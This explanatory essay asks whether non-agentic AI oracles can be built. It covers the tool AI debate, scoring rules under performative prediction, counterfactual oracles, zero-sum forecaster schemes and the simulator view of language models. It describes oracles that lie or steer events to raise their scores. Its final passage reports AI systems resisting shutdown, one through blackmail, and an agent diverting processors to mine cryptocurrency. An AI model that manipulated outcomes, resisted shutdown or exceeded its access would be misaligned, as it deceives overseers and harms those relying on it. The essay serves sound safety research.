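# Can a non-agentic oracle be built, and is it enough to keep agents out of its training data?

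## What is an oracle, and what would make it non-agentic?

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only outputs are answers or predictions. It might estimate the chance that a drug works or identify the weak joint in a bridge design, but it would leave any action to people. An agent is a system that chooses its actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Researchers who worry about very capable AI mostly worry about agents, because a capable system that pursues the wrong outcomes may resist correction. An oracle seems to offer the knowledge of a capable system without pursuing outcomes.

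An oracle is a system confined to answering questions, but its answers have effects, and it could still choose its answers for those effects. A non-agentic oracle must also have no preference over what happens as a result of its outputs, whatever it knows about agents. Researchers dispute whether a powerful oracle can meet that condition. One proposal is to keep agents out of the training data, on the theory that the model would then have nothing to learn agency from.

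### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "Oracle AI", according to the LessWrong forum's reference entry *Oracle AI*. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world "except by answering questions". Those answers can still have large effects if many people act on them.

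Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarised in Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 15* (2014), distinguishes four types of AI: oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. Bostrom counts the pocket calculator as a narrow oracle with superhuman ability. He also thought that each type could more or less emulate the others, so the types differ more in how people control them than in what they could ultimately do. *Oracle*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, instead classes oracles as genies built only to answer questions.

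None of this settles whether an oracle has goals. Bostrom allowed for an oracle that is a rational agent restricted to answering questions, and for one that is a mere "tool". A reader's comment under Grace's next instalment, *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, quotes his definition of a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". That definition is about what the designers intended, so a system could meet it and still turn out to be goal-directed.

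### The "tool AI" exchange of 2012

The best-known case for an oracle without goals came from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen traces the idea to July 2011, when Karnofsky discussed an earlier exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Karnofsky developed it in May 2012 as a criticism of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that hoped to build powerful agents with safe goals. In that text, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), he accuses the institute of ignoring a safer design.

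Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores many routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can take the route, change the settings or ignore the advice. Nothing in the program gains when the user follows its advice, so Karnofsky saw no reason for it to trick anybody.

Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two short sets of instructions that begin the same way. Both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions score well. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in most or all modern software, and so replace the execution with a report. He answered the worry that a system must act in the world to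 gather data by saying that a tool takes D as fixed and can print a recommendation to collect more.

Karnofsky distinguished his tool from the oracles the institute had discussed. He took those to be either hostile agents locked in a box or agents carefully designed to want to be helpful. All three are oracles in the broad sense, since they output only answers, but the tool is the only one that is supposed to be non-agentic.

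Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had argued in an older essay that a question-answerer needs goals "in order to decide how to think". He argued that it has to plan how it acquires knowledge and pick one apt answer from an enormous number of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague, and it does seem to conflate selecting an answer for its accuracy with selecting it for its effects on the world. As Grace points out, a machine can arrive at a very specific answer by doing only the first.

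Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) goes further and argues that "tool" is an English label, while what a system does depends on the mathematics it runs. Karnofsky had sketched his program for Tallinn in a few lines of code. It turns the user's request into a scoring function, loops over all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, and reports the best one. Yudkowsky counted four things the sketch leaves unexplained: how the program understands what the user wants, how it models the world, how it finds good plans without checking every possible one, and how it explains the plan it chooses.

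His main objection concerned how the program would explain its answers. The chess computer Deep Blue's full reason for recommending a pawn move is a search tree with billions of lines of play. If a future oracle explained why a certain DNA sequence yields a protein that cures cancer, no human may be able to check the explanation. Users would soon demand plans they can understand, so the designers would have to specify what makes an explanation good, for instance how closely the user's beliefs match reality after reading it. The program would then be choosing its words for their effect on the user's mind.

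Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no treatment cost.

Karnofsky's sketch could describe two kinds of program, and the example works against only one of them. A comment under Karnofsky's reposted text points out that the prediction step might estimate what follows if humans carry out the action, or what follows if this computation outputs the action. A program of the first kind might still rank suicide as an easy way to end the disease, but it would print that recommendation and the patient would decline. Only a program that scores its own outputs by their results could favour a false or self-fulfilling prognosis. Grace draws the same distinction with paperclips. One search looks for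 a plan that the user could follow to make many paperclips, while another looks for words that, once said to the user, lead to many paperclips. The search over plans ranks an effective plan that sounds repellent above a weaker plan that sounds attractive, so it doesn't favour persuasive wording.

Karnofsky seems right that these are different designs and that one is much safer, but Yudkowsky also seems right that calling a system a tool doesn't show which one its makers built. Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally gives advice rather than acting, pointing out that computers reallocate memory without user approval, cars apply stability control, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

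### How current models come about

The two men were arguing about programs with a scoring step that someone had written and could inspect. Today's large models have no such visible step. Developers set up a training process that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model performs well.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word (strictly the next token, which may be a fragment of a word). The training program then applies a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, then moves on to the next stretch. The result is a predictor, a model trained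 to assign probabilities to data or statements. Someone can also run a predictor forward by drawing a word from its probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. Used this way, it is a simulator, because it generates a process step by step instead of a single answer. If the text is a story about a swindler, the swindler is a simulated agent, but that doesn't automatically make the model an agent.

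Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining and trains the model on its own outputs. A human rater or an automatic check scores each output, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Nobody needs to know the right output beforehand, so the method suits tasks such as winning a game or getting a program to run. But the score can depend on the output's effects. This doesn't happen in pretraining on a fixed archive, because the next word in an old newspaper stays the same whatever the model predicts.

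### Agency as three matters of degree

LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI, is trying to build a non-agentic predictor. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) outlines this predictor and defines "agentic" fairly precisely. It treats agency as a product of three things, each of which comes in degrees.

An entity is agentic to the extent that it scores high on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to it. Goal-directedness is the degree to which its behaviour favours some outcomes over others, all else being equal; Fornasiere and colleagues describe it as breaking a symmetry between outcomes that the evidence alone would leave intact. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning, and how efficiently the entity acquires and uses them. Removing any one of the three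 should lower the risk substantially. Even a highly intelligent system with strong goals cannot affect the world if it has no affordances, and one with many affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in one direction rather than another.

An oracle's affordances can never fall to zero, because people read its answers. Its builders also want it to be intelligent. Making it non-agentic therefore depends mostly on limiting its goal-directedness. Some simple machines are a useful test of the definition.

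A weighing scale is easy. It can display a number, it favours no number over another, and it knows nothing.

A thermostat is harder to classify. It switches a heater on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when the room is warm. Its behaviour favours one temperature over the rest, so on LawZero's wording it seems slightly goal-directed. Grace uses a stricter notion, which excludes systems that react directly to stimuli or follow rules without regard to consequences. If an electrician crossed the wires so that the "on" signal started a cooler, the thermostat would run the cooler for as long as the room stayed cold. It follows a rule about a switch, and the preference for 20 degrees belongs to whoever set the dial, so Grace's notion excludes it. The disagreement between the two definitions matters little for a device with one switch and no ability to learn.

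Fornasiere and colleagues treat a chess engine as a clear example of goal-directedness because it prefers winning to losing, while Karnofsky listed the chess engine Rybka as an example of a tool. Both descriptions fit. The engine's preference covers only positions on a board, and it has no representation of the opponent's nerves or the building's power supply, so it has nothing outside the game to steer. How much of the world a system's preference covers matters at least as much as whether it has one.

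The last two machines differ by a single number. Take a classifier that looks at scans and gives the probability p of a tumour, and suppose that among scans of a certain appearance a fraction q really do show one. Training on log likelihood uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining, so the average penalty on these scans is

−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)],

and it is smallest when p = q. The classifier does best by giving the true frequency. Now double the weight on the tumour class. The average penalty becomes

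−[2q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)],

and the minimum moves to p = 2q/(1 + q). Where half of the scans show tumours, the classifier answers 67%. Where a tenth do, it answers 18%.

Fornasiere and colleagues say that the plain classifier is not goal-directed, because its objective follows naturally from making observations, but that the weighted one does have a preference. The preference is minimal, since the weighted classifier does nothing to bring tumours about. A hospital might choose the weighting on purpose because a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, but the output then reflects somebody's interest as well as the evidence. The example shows that a system that only answers can still depart from neutrality by consistently leaning away from the evidence. If people act on its answers, that lean pushes the world in one direction.

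Putting every tumour scan into the training set twice has exactly the same effect as doubling its weight. So a decision about data can introduce the lean even when the objective is still plain log likelihood. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a model of human text as not goal-directed relative to its training corpus, and that qualification matters because the corpus itself can introduce the lean.

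### Predicting agents and being one

A historian of war can know a great deal about other people's goals without sharing them. She can explain why a general divided his army, say which road he would have taken had the bridge been down, and draft an order in his style that might fool an archivist. She can do all this without wanting the city taken or basing her conclusions on what would serve his goals. But if she trims her account of a massacre so that a border treaty will pass, she becomes an agent with respect to the treaty, because she is now choosing her sentences for their effects, even though her knowledge hasn't changed.

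The comparison is imperfect, since historians have aims of their own and at best set them aside at work, while a non-agentic oracle would have none to set aside. But it suggests a test. Hold the evidence fixed, vary only what will follow from giving the answer, and see whether the answer moves. (The test needs more care where giving the answer changes the very thing that the question is about.)

A system can know about agents without being one, and the reverse is also possible. An honest historian knows about agents but doesn't try to steer events. A hand-written chess engine, built without any data about people, pursues a goal but contains no information about agents. Fornasiere and colleagues build on this distinction. They want a model that predicts everything from the motion of particles to the behaviour of humans and AI systems, but has no more stake in the result than the law of gravity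 does. Their definition doesn't require the model to be ignorant of agents.

Language models make the line harder to see because they can write the general's orders as well as describe them. Fornasiere and colleagues note that a model that samples words according to the statistics of human language often behaves like an agent because it imitates humans, who are agents. Some researchers hold that such a model is only a simulator and that the agency belongs to the characters it generates. Their claim is about what training on human text produces, so the definitions alone cannot establish it.

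### Where agency can enter

An oracle can become agentic through its training objective. If its score depends on the effects of its answers, training will favour answers whose effects raise the score. Even scoring for accuracy might do this, because some predictions change how likely the predicted event is. Researchers call this performative prediction.

Agency can also come from the world being modelled. Most available text is agent-containing data, meaning data that describe agents, were written by agents, or were shaped by agents' choices. A good predictor of such data has to represent what agents do, and when people run it forward as a simulator, agents may appear in what it generates.

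Agency could also come from the internal workings of the trained model. Training selects for performance but leaves open how the model achieves it, so a process that pursues goals, called an inner optimiser, could in principle arise without anyone having designed it. Fornasiere and colleagues regard both a randomly initialised network and an ideal disinterested scientist as non-agentic. They think the difficulty lies in what the model might pick up on the way from the first to the second.

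Finally, people can supply the agency themselves by asking an oracle what to do next, carrying out the reply, reporting what happened and asking again. A scaffold, which is ordinary code that determines what a model is asked and how its answers are used, can run the same loop without a human.

Leaving agents out of the training data, or training only on physics or biology, directly changes only one item in this list, the modelled world. The objective can stay the same, and the finished model can be put into a scaffold as easily as any other. Different data may well produce different internal workings, but only indirectly, through the training process.

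## Does rewarding accurate prediction give a system a reason to steer the world?

An oracle scored for accuracy can raise its score by improving its predictions or, if its answers affect what happens, by making the world easier to predict. This is true even when its training data contain no agents.

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, by Abram Demski, is an informal story about an imaginary prediction machine. People want the machine only to predict, and the danger is that it produces self-fulfilling prophecies. Demski linked the story to both oracles and inner optimisers. Whether a real system has this problem depends on how its developers score it and how training uses the score.

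### What a proper scoring rule rewards

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Let p be the probability that a forecaster announces for some event, and q the probability that the forecaster actually believes. The log score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects to earn

S(p, q) = q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

A scoring rule is proper if honestly announcing p = q gives the highest possible expected score, and strictly proper if every other announcement gives a lower one. The log score is strictly proper. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a score of −0.61 from announcing 30%, −0.69 from 50% and −0.76 from 10%. The log score is the pretraining penalty with its sign reversed, which is why the plain tumour classifier did best by giving the true frequency. The quadratic score, 1 − (p − y)²,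 where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, is also strictly proper.

All of this assumes that the forecast doesn't change q. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Many forecasts, called performative predictions, do influence the event. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) gives the example of the Federal Reserve predicting a recession, which leads companies to build fewer factories and makes a recession more likely. A forecast of heavy traffic makes heavy traffic less likely, because some drivers take another road.

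### Two accurate forecasts of one bank run

A fixed point is a forecast that stays accurate after people have heard it. In symbols, f(p) = p, where f(p) is the chance of the event once the forecaster has announced p. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use fixed points as their standard of honesty because a user can rely on such a forecast. Some situations have several fixed points.

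Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's forecast of a run on a bank. If the forecast is below 50%, most depositors ignore it and the chance of a run is 30%. If the forecast is 50% or more, many of them withdraw their money and the chance is 98%. The oracle can announce 30% and be right, or announce 98% and be right. The expected log scores are

0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ −0.61

0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02 ≈ −0.10.

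Over a hundred such banks, an oracle that always announces 30% would score about −61 in total, and one that always announces 98% would score about −10. Anyone who chose between them by score would keep the second, which causes bank runs.

The advantage comes from making the outcome predictable, whether or not the outcome is harmful. If the chance of a run among calm depositors were 1%, the calm forecast would win with a score of about −0.06. Oesterheld and colleagues give their own bank-run example, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the log score, 10% and 90% score equally, and 60% scores much lower.

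In *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, Treutlein and Hudson prove that under any strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes symmetrically, the further of two fixed points from 50% always scores higher. In the bank example, an oracle that keeps announcing 30% scores −1.20 when a run happens and −0.36 when it doesn't, so a lower chance of a run would raise its expected score even if its forecast stayed the same. Changing the forecast to match the lower chance raises the expected score again, because the rule is strictly proper. Every fixed point below 30% therefore beats 30%, and by symmetry so does every one above 70%. An asymmetric rule can favour one particular outcome, and Treutlein and Hudson construct strictly proper rules that always favour the fixed point at which the event is more likely.

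None of this requires the oracle to know anything about depositors. Replace them with a furnace controller that opens the fuel valve wider when the forecast of a hot hour is high. The records now hold only temperatures and valve positions, but the same two numbers could be self-consistent and the scores would be the same. (An engineer chose the controller's rule, so strictly speaking an agent's choices shaped even these records. The push towards the hot furnace still comes from the scoring.)

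A situation with only one self-consistent forecast is safer, but the oracle still has an incentive to steer. Suppose that each percentage point added to a forecast adds a quarter of a point to the true chance, and that the only self-consistent forecast is 30%. Under the quadratic score, announcing 30% earns 0.790 on average. Announcing 20% lowers the true chance to 27.5% and earns 0.795, the highest average score possible here. The best-scoring oracle therefore announces a forecast that is 7.5 points too low, because making the outcome slightly more predictable raises its score by more than the inaccuracy lowers it.

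Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about f, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. They also simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes each, using the quadratic score. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities it produced was 0.10 on average. Outcomes in these simulations responded linearly to forecasts, so this figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate of the error in real forecasts.

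In their earlier post, Treutlein and Hudson compare such an oracle to a trader who has bought many contracts that pay out if an event occurs. The trader has a stake in the event, and may buy a few more contracts at a loss if this makes the event more likely. They conclude that oracles which maximise a score in this way "essentially act like agents".

For yes-or-no questions, a better scoring rule can nearly remove the incentive to steer events. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accuracy, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. However, these rules may penalize an error near one probability exponentially more than the same error near another, so a model trained under them might be much less accurate where the penalties are small. They also prove that no proper rule achieves arbitrary accuracy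 when there are three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, modeled yes-or-no forecasts with audits. Strictly proper rules also failed to deter manipulation in that model, but a simple class of rules that Chan constructed did deter it.

### Fitting the past and selecting on results

The calculations so far assume a forecaster that maximises its score and takes its own influence into account. Critics of the Predict-O-Matic worry reply that nobody builds predictors that way. Developers fit a model to past observations and then extrapolate, whereas the worry assumes a consequentialist, a system that picks its outputs for their consequences, which has been confined and told to forecast. If a weak tendency to skew forecasts to influence events appeared during training, it would make the forecasts less accurate and bring no compensating reward, so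 training would weaken it.

The bank example shows how much the training procedure matters. Suppose first that developers train the oracle on past cases in which a bank run either happened or didn't. The model's forecasts can't change those outcomes. Announcing 98% for a bank that had a 30% chance of failing scores −2.74 on average, while the honest forecast scores −0.61. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, observe that a model trained on historical data may never learn to use its influence on outcomes, since doing so gives no advantage there.

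Now suppose that developers publish each forecast, wait for the outcome and adjust the model a little. An ordinary gradient update raises the announced probability if the run happened and lowers it if not, without accounting for the forecast's effect on the outcome. If the oracle starts by announcing 40%, runs happen 30% of the time and its forecast drifts down to 30%. If it starts at 60%, runs happen 98% of the time and its forecast drifts up to 98%. The procedure may well settle on the harmful forecast, but only because of where it started, since the update never compares the two forecasts' expected scores of −0.61 and −0.10.

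That comparison does happen when developers choose between models by how well their published forecasts scored. They might release one model's forecasts in some towns and another's in others, then keep the model with the higher average score. Treutlein and Hudson name several training methods that have the same effect. Policy-gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, make a forecast more likely to be repeated if it scored well. Q-learning estimates the score that each possible forecast would earn, and here it would find that 98% earns the most. An automated search over training settings could introduce the incentive without developers noticing if it keeps the settings with the best total score on live forecasts.

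Current pretraining is like training on the archive of old bank runs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) compares pretraining to predicting what a set of cameras recorded, where the "camera" is the whole process that collected and prepared text from the internet. A training process is called consequence-invariant if its updates never depend on what the model's deployed outputs cause.

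Later archives complicate this a little, because they will describe a world in which people had read earlier models' forecasts. Training on them resembles repeated risk minimisation, a procedure that Treutlein and Hudson take from the machine-learning literature on performative prediction. It fits each new forecast to the outcomes that the last one produced. If the forecasts converge, they converge to a fixed point, but again nothing in the procedure favours more predictable fixed points over less predictable ones.

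Pretraining is only part of how companies produce and choose models. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which influence-seeking could arise although nobody designed for it:

- The model might carry out an internal search for the forecast with the best expected score.
- Selection other than gradient descent might act on it, including economic competition between providers.
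- A model trained only on the past might generalise badly to a setting where it does have influence.
- Future developers might stop using gradient-based updates altogether.

Competition seems the most ordinary of these. If banks buy forecasts from whichever provider has the best record, the market selects for forecasts that scored well on real outcomes, even when every provider trains only on archives. Reinforcement learning doesn't always create the incentive, because a company can reward a model for forecasting questions whose answers it already has on file, and the forecasts can't change those answers. The incentive depends on whether the outcome comes after the forecast and responds to it.

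The critics therefore seem right that pretraining gives no reward for steering. Their opponents answer that a very capable model would know that its deployed forecasts affect events, and might use that knowledge to steer them. The mathematics of scoring cannot settle this, because the claim is about what a model may come to want without being rewarded for it.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

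Some people will still want to score an oracle on future events, since the past is a poor guide to some questions. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, proposed the counterfactual oracle for this purpose. After the oracle produces an answer, a random device has a small chance, say 1%, of hiding the answer before anyone reads it. The operators score the answer only in those cases, once they know the outcome. In the other 99%, they read the answer and don't score it.

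An answer that nobody reads cannot influence depositors. The oracle doesn't know beforehand which answers the device will erase, so its best policy is always to forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer. At the bank, the depositors stay calm if they see no forecast, so a forecast of 30% again scores −0.61 and a forecast of 98% scores −2.74, which removes the oracle's incentive to cause a run.

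The most obvious drawback is a shortage of training data. With a 1% chance of erasure, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred on average. Raising that chance would provide more training data but leave fewer usable answers.

The oracle also doesn't quite answer the question people usually have, because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads officials to impose social distancing, which then prevents the cases. A counterfactual oracle would correctly forecast many cases in the world where officials hear nothing, but once they read the forecast and act on it, it no longer describes what will happen. It is still useful as long as the officials understand that it is a warning.

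The problem grows as people depend more on the oracle. If they treat a missing answer as a fault and ask again the next day, the oracle may forecast that everyone waits on a day when it is silent. If industries plan around its answers, it may forecast the disruption its silence would cause. A second oracle that answers while the first is silent also reintroduces influence over the outcome, so the operators would have to treat the two as erased together. Each score must cover only the current question, because otherwise an oracle could gain from an answer that makes later questions easier.

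### Asking about each possible action

Another remedy is to forecast the outcome of each action people might take. Boeken and colleagues show how this fixes the Covid forecast. In their simplified version, officials impose distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% then leads to few cases, while a forecast of 50% or less leads to many, so no single number can be right. But officials can be given two correct forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. Both stay true whatever the officials do after hearing them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly predicts temperatures for each of several pollution scenarios.

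Boeken and colleagues use a causal graph to state the precise condition for this. Roughly, all of the forecast's influence on the outcome must pass through the action, and no hidden common cause may link the action and the outcome. So the list of actions has to be detailed. Hudson gives the example of someone who chooses a restaurant for lunch without specifying a dish. The oracle could still influence the choice of dish, for instance by predicting that the diner won't enjoy the meal, so that the diner picks something cheap. The bank run is harder still, because thousands of depositors choose separately and there is no single decision to ask about.

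Another of Hudson's examples shows that an oracle can have a reason to lie even when the list of actions is complete. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type die 90% of the time without the extra care and 20% of the time with it. If the oracle announces a single number, it will be wrong, because announcing anything above 70% lowers the risk to 20% and announcing anything else leaves it at 90%. Announcing 90% triggers the care and earns an expected log score of −1.86. The best-scoring announcement is exactly 70%, which earns −0.44 because it does not trigger the care and 90% of the patients die.

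Suppose the doctors ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. If the oracle honestly forecasts that 20% will die with the care and 90% without it, the doctors provide the care, and the oracle scores −0.50 for its forecast of 20%. If it instead says that more than 90% will die even with the care, the doctors see no benefit and withhold it. The oracle then gets a higher score, −0.33, for its accurate forecast of 90% without care, and nobody tests its false forecast. Hudson cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that this is a general problem. With a single forecaster and a symmetric scoring rule, a decision-maker cannot always be sure of taking the action they would prefer if they knew the truth.

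There are ways around the proof, but each has a drawback. The doctors could choose treatments partly at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested, but they would sometimes have to choose a treatment they believe is terrible. They could reward the oracle according to how good the result is, but then somebody has to define what counts as good, which is a large part of what makes AI alignment difficult.

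Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring the gap between the forecast and the probability that it brings about. If p is the forecast probability of a yes-or-no event, and y₁ and y₂ are two independent outcomes under that forecast, then (p − y₁)(p − y₂) is an unbiased estimate of the squared gap. Because this method needs two outcomes, it would suit a hospital with many similar patients but not a war or a currency crisis, which happens only once.

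### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's own solution keeps the conditional questions and adds a second forecaster. Each forecaster's reward is its accuracy score minus the other's (or minus the average of the others, if there are more than two), so the rewards always add up to zero. If both forecasters are honest, switching the doctors to the more predictable option would raise both accuracy scores equally, so neither forecaster would gain.

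When the oracles disagree, the doctors in Hudson's main version consider only the most favourable forecast for each action, then take the action that looks best. Suppose one oracle dishonestly forecasts that 95% will die despite the extra care, while the other honestly forecasts 20%. The doctors go by the 20% and provide the care. The dishonest oracle's accuracy score is −2.41 and the honest one's is −0.50. Subtracting the other's score from each leaves the dishonest oracle with −1.91 and the honest one with +1.91. An oracle that made a bad treatment look good would also lose, because the doctors would choose that treatment and the forecast would then be scored against the real outcomes.

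Hudson proves that, with two or more forecasters, every equilibrium of this arrangement leads the decision-maker to the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. In an equilibrium, no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. Forecasts for the chosen action are also honest in every equilibrium. Forecasts for the other actions may be dishonest, but a large enough lie about one of them would let a rival gain by changing its report. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum rules of this type can have the property, and concludes that the incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build it in.

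The decision-maker can narrow down a long list of actions by splitting it in half, asking which half to keep, and repeating. A million actions take about twenty comparisons.

Hudson also tested the method in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker chose actions based on the forecasts. Hudson deliberately let the models learn during training from their effect on those choices. Models without the zero-sum score became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took. However, their accuracy across all the actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Models with the zero-sum score kept improving on both counts. The score also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate, and one version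 did so faster than removing the incentive to manipulate.

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and this seems to be its weakest point. Suppose one oracle predicts a certain drug's effects much more accurately than its rival. Its zero-sum score is highest when the doctors choose that drug, because the rival's errors are largest there. The oracle therefore has a reason to steer the doctors towards that drug. Hudson leaves unequal information to future work, but considers it less of a concern when both forecasts come from the same model.

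## Does a model trained on human text become an agent or only model agents?

Pretraining on a fixed archive doesn't reward a model for influencing events, but the archive is full of records of people trying to influence them. Fundraisers ask for money, lawyers argue for their clients and chess players try to win. To predict their words and moves well, a model has to learn something about their goals. Researchers disagree about whether it also develops goals of its own.

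### What a maze walker costs to describe

A maze example shows why a predictor would represent goals. Someone makes 200 moves through a large maze, choosing one of four directions each time. Recording each choice takes 2 bits (a bit is one yes-or-no answer), so a plain list of the moves takes 400 bits.

Now suppose that the walker is heading for one of the maze's 1,024 cells and takes the best step 95% of the time. Assume for simplicity that exactly one step is best at each point, and that mistakes fall equally on the other three. Naming the goal cell takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The moves then follow from the goal, apart from the mistakes. Recording whether each move was a mistake takes on average

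−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.286 bits,

or about 57 bits for the whole walk. About ten moves will be mistakes, and recording which wrong direction the walker took adds 1.58 bits each time, or about 16 bits. The total is about 83 bits plus the cost of a planner, a procedure that works out the best step towards any given cell. A planner might take thousands of bits to write down, which would be a bad bargain for a single walk. But one planner serves every walk through the maze, and each walk saves about 317 bits.

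The pretraining loss measures the same thing in nats. It averages 1.39 per move for a predictor that treats the four directions as equally likely, and 0.25 for one that has the planner and the goal.

The predictor can infer the goal from the walker's moves, so it doesn't need to be given the goal. Say two cells are equally likely to be the goal, and at the next fork one lies to the left and the other to the right. The walker turns left. A walker heading for the left-hand cell would turn left 95% of the time, and one heading for the right-hand cell would do so only 1.7% of the time, so the left-hand cell now has a probability of 98%. If a predictor starts with equal odds on all 1,024 cells and updates this way, its total log loss over the walk is at most 10 bits higher than that of a predictor given the goal from the start.

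Goals don't always help predict behavior, though. If the walker keeps a hand on the left wall, that short rule predicts the moves better than any destination does. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus for the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that a single goal is a poor summary of human text as a whole. Authors want incompatible things and pursue them badly, and many words, such as the year in a date stamp, aren't anybody's attempt to achieve anything.

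The maze example is consistent with this, since the same planner produces all thousand walks even though each has a different cell as its goal. A good predictor of human text might therefore contain general machinery for working out what a person with a given goal does next, and infer the goal separately for each text.

### The simulator view

Janus compares a pretrained language model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to the things that obey those laws. The same laws govern a shark and a falling rock, but the laws don't have the shark's goals. Likewise, a model can continue a story as the villain and then as the detective. If the scene ends, the villain disappears and nothing in the model tries to keep him going. Janus argues that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective, at any level of skill up to its own, and calls this the prediction orthogonality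 thesis.

Janus thinks people mistake a wrong answer in generated text for the limit of what the model can do, which is roughly like concluding from a student's failed exam that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course. The wrong answer shows what one simulated writer would have written, and another prompt might get the right answer from the same model.

The claim that a model is a "simulator" is about the text the model produces when someone runs it. It doesn't require the network to run an internal replica of the Earth, though the word can misleadingly suggest that.

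Janus also rejects the idea that the model is an agent whose one goal is accurate prediction. We would expect such an agent to try to make text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being switched off, but pretraining rewards none of these behaviors.

The essay argues just as firmly that a pretrained model isn't an oracle. A question in the prompt is only more text to continue, and training rewards the likely continuation whether or not it is true. People follow questions with jokes, common errors and further questions. Anyone who wants an oracle has to write a prompt whose most likely continuation is a correct answer, and the answer then comes from another simulated character.

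The comparison with physics seems weakest on intelligence, because a predictor has to make inferences and gravity doesn't. Critics of the simulator view give the example of a web page that lists a large number followed by its two prime factors. The page's author started with the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right sees the product first and would have to factor it to predict the primes. Good prediction can therefore require abilities that no author needed and that don't belong to any character in the text. These abilities make the model more than a passive set of rules, though they don't amount to goals.

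Goals that nearly everyone shares also pose a problem. If every walker in the training data heads for the same cell, the best predictor can store that cell once as a fixed part of itself. When run forward, it then produces a walker that always heads there without prompting, and on familiar mazes nobody could tell it from an agent with that goal. Conjecture's essay leaves open whether a simulator and a reward-seeking agent would converge if one reward-maximising agent had produced all the data. Human text is much more varied, but a few aims, such as staying alive, appear in a great deal of it.

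### Implicit agency

LawZero, the non-profit that is trying to build a non-agentic predictor, thinks that such aims do get into the model. Its *Goals Without Authors* uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. Agency is explicit when engineers put a model in a loop and instruct it to keep acting until the task is done. According to LawZero, implicit agency starts in pretraining, because a model that imitates people who express goals learns to be goal-directed and picks up some of their goals. Reinforcement learning then develops this agency further. For example, LawZero connects the human wish not to die with observations of AI systems resisting shutdown.

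Its evidence comes mostly from incidents and staged tests. In December 2025, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that one of their agents had connected to an outside address and diverted company processors to mining cryptocurrency. In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, models from several developers controlled a fictional company's email account and resorted to blackmail when they faced shutdown.

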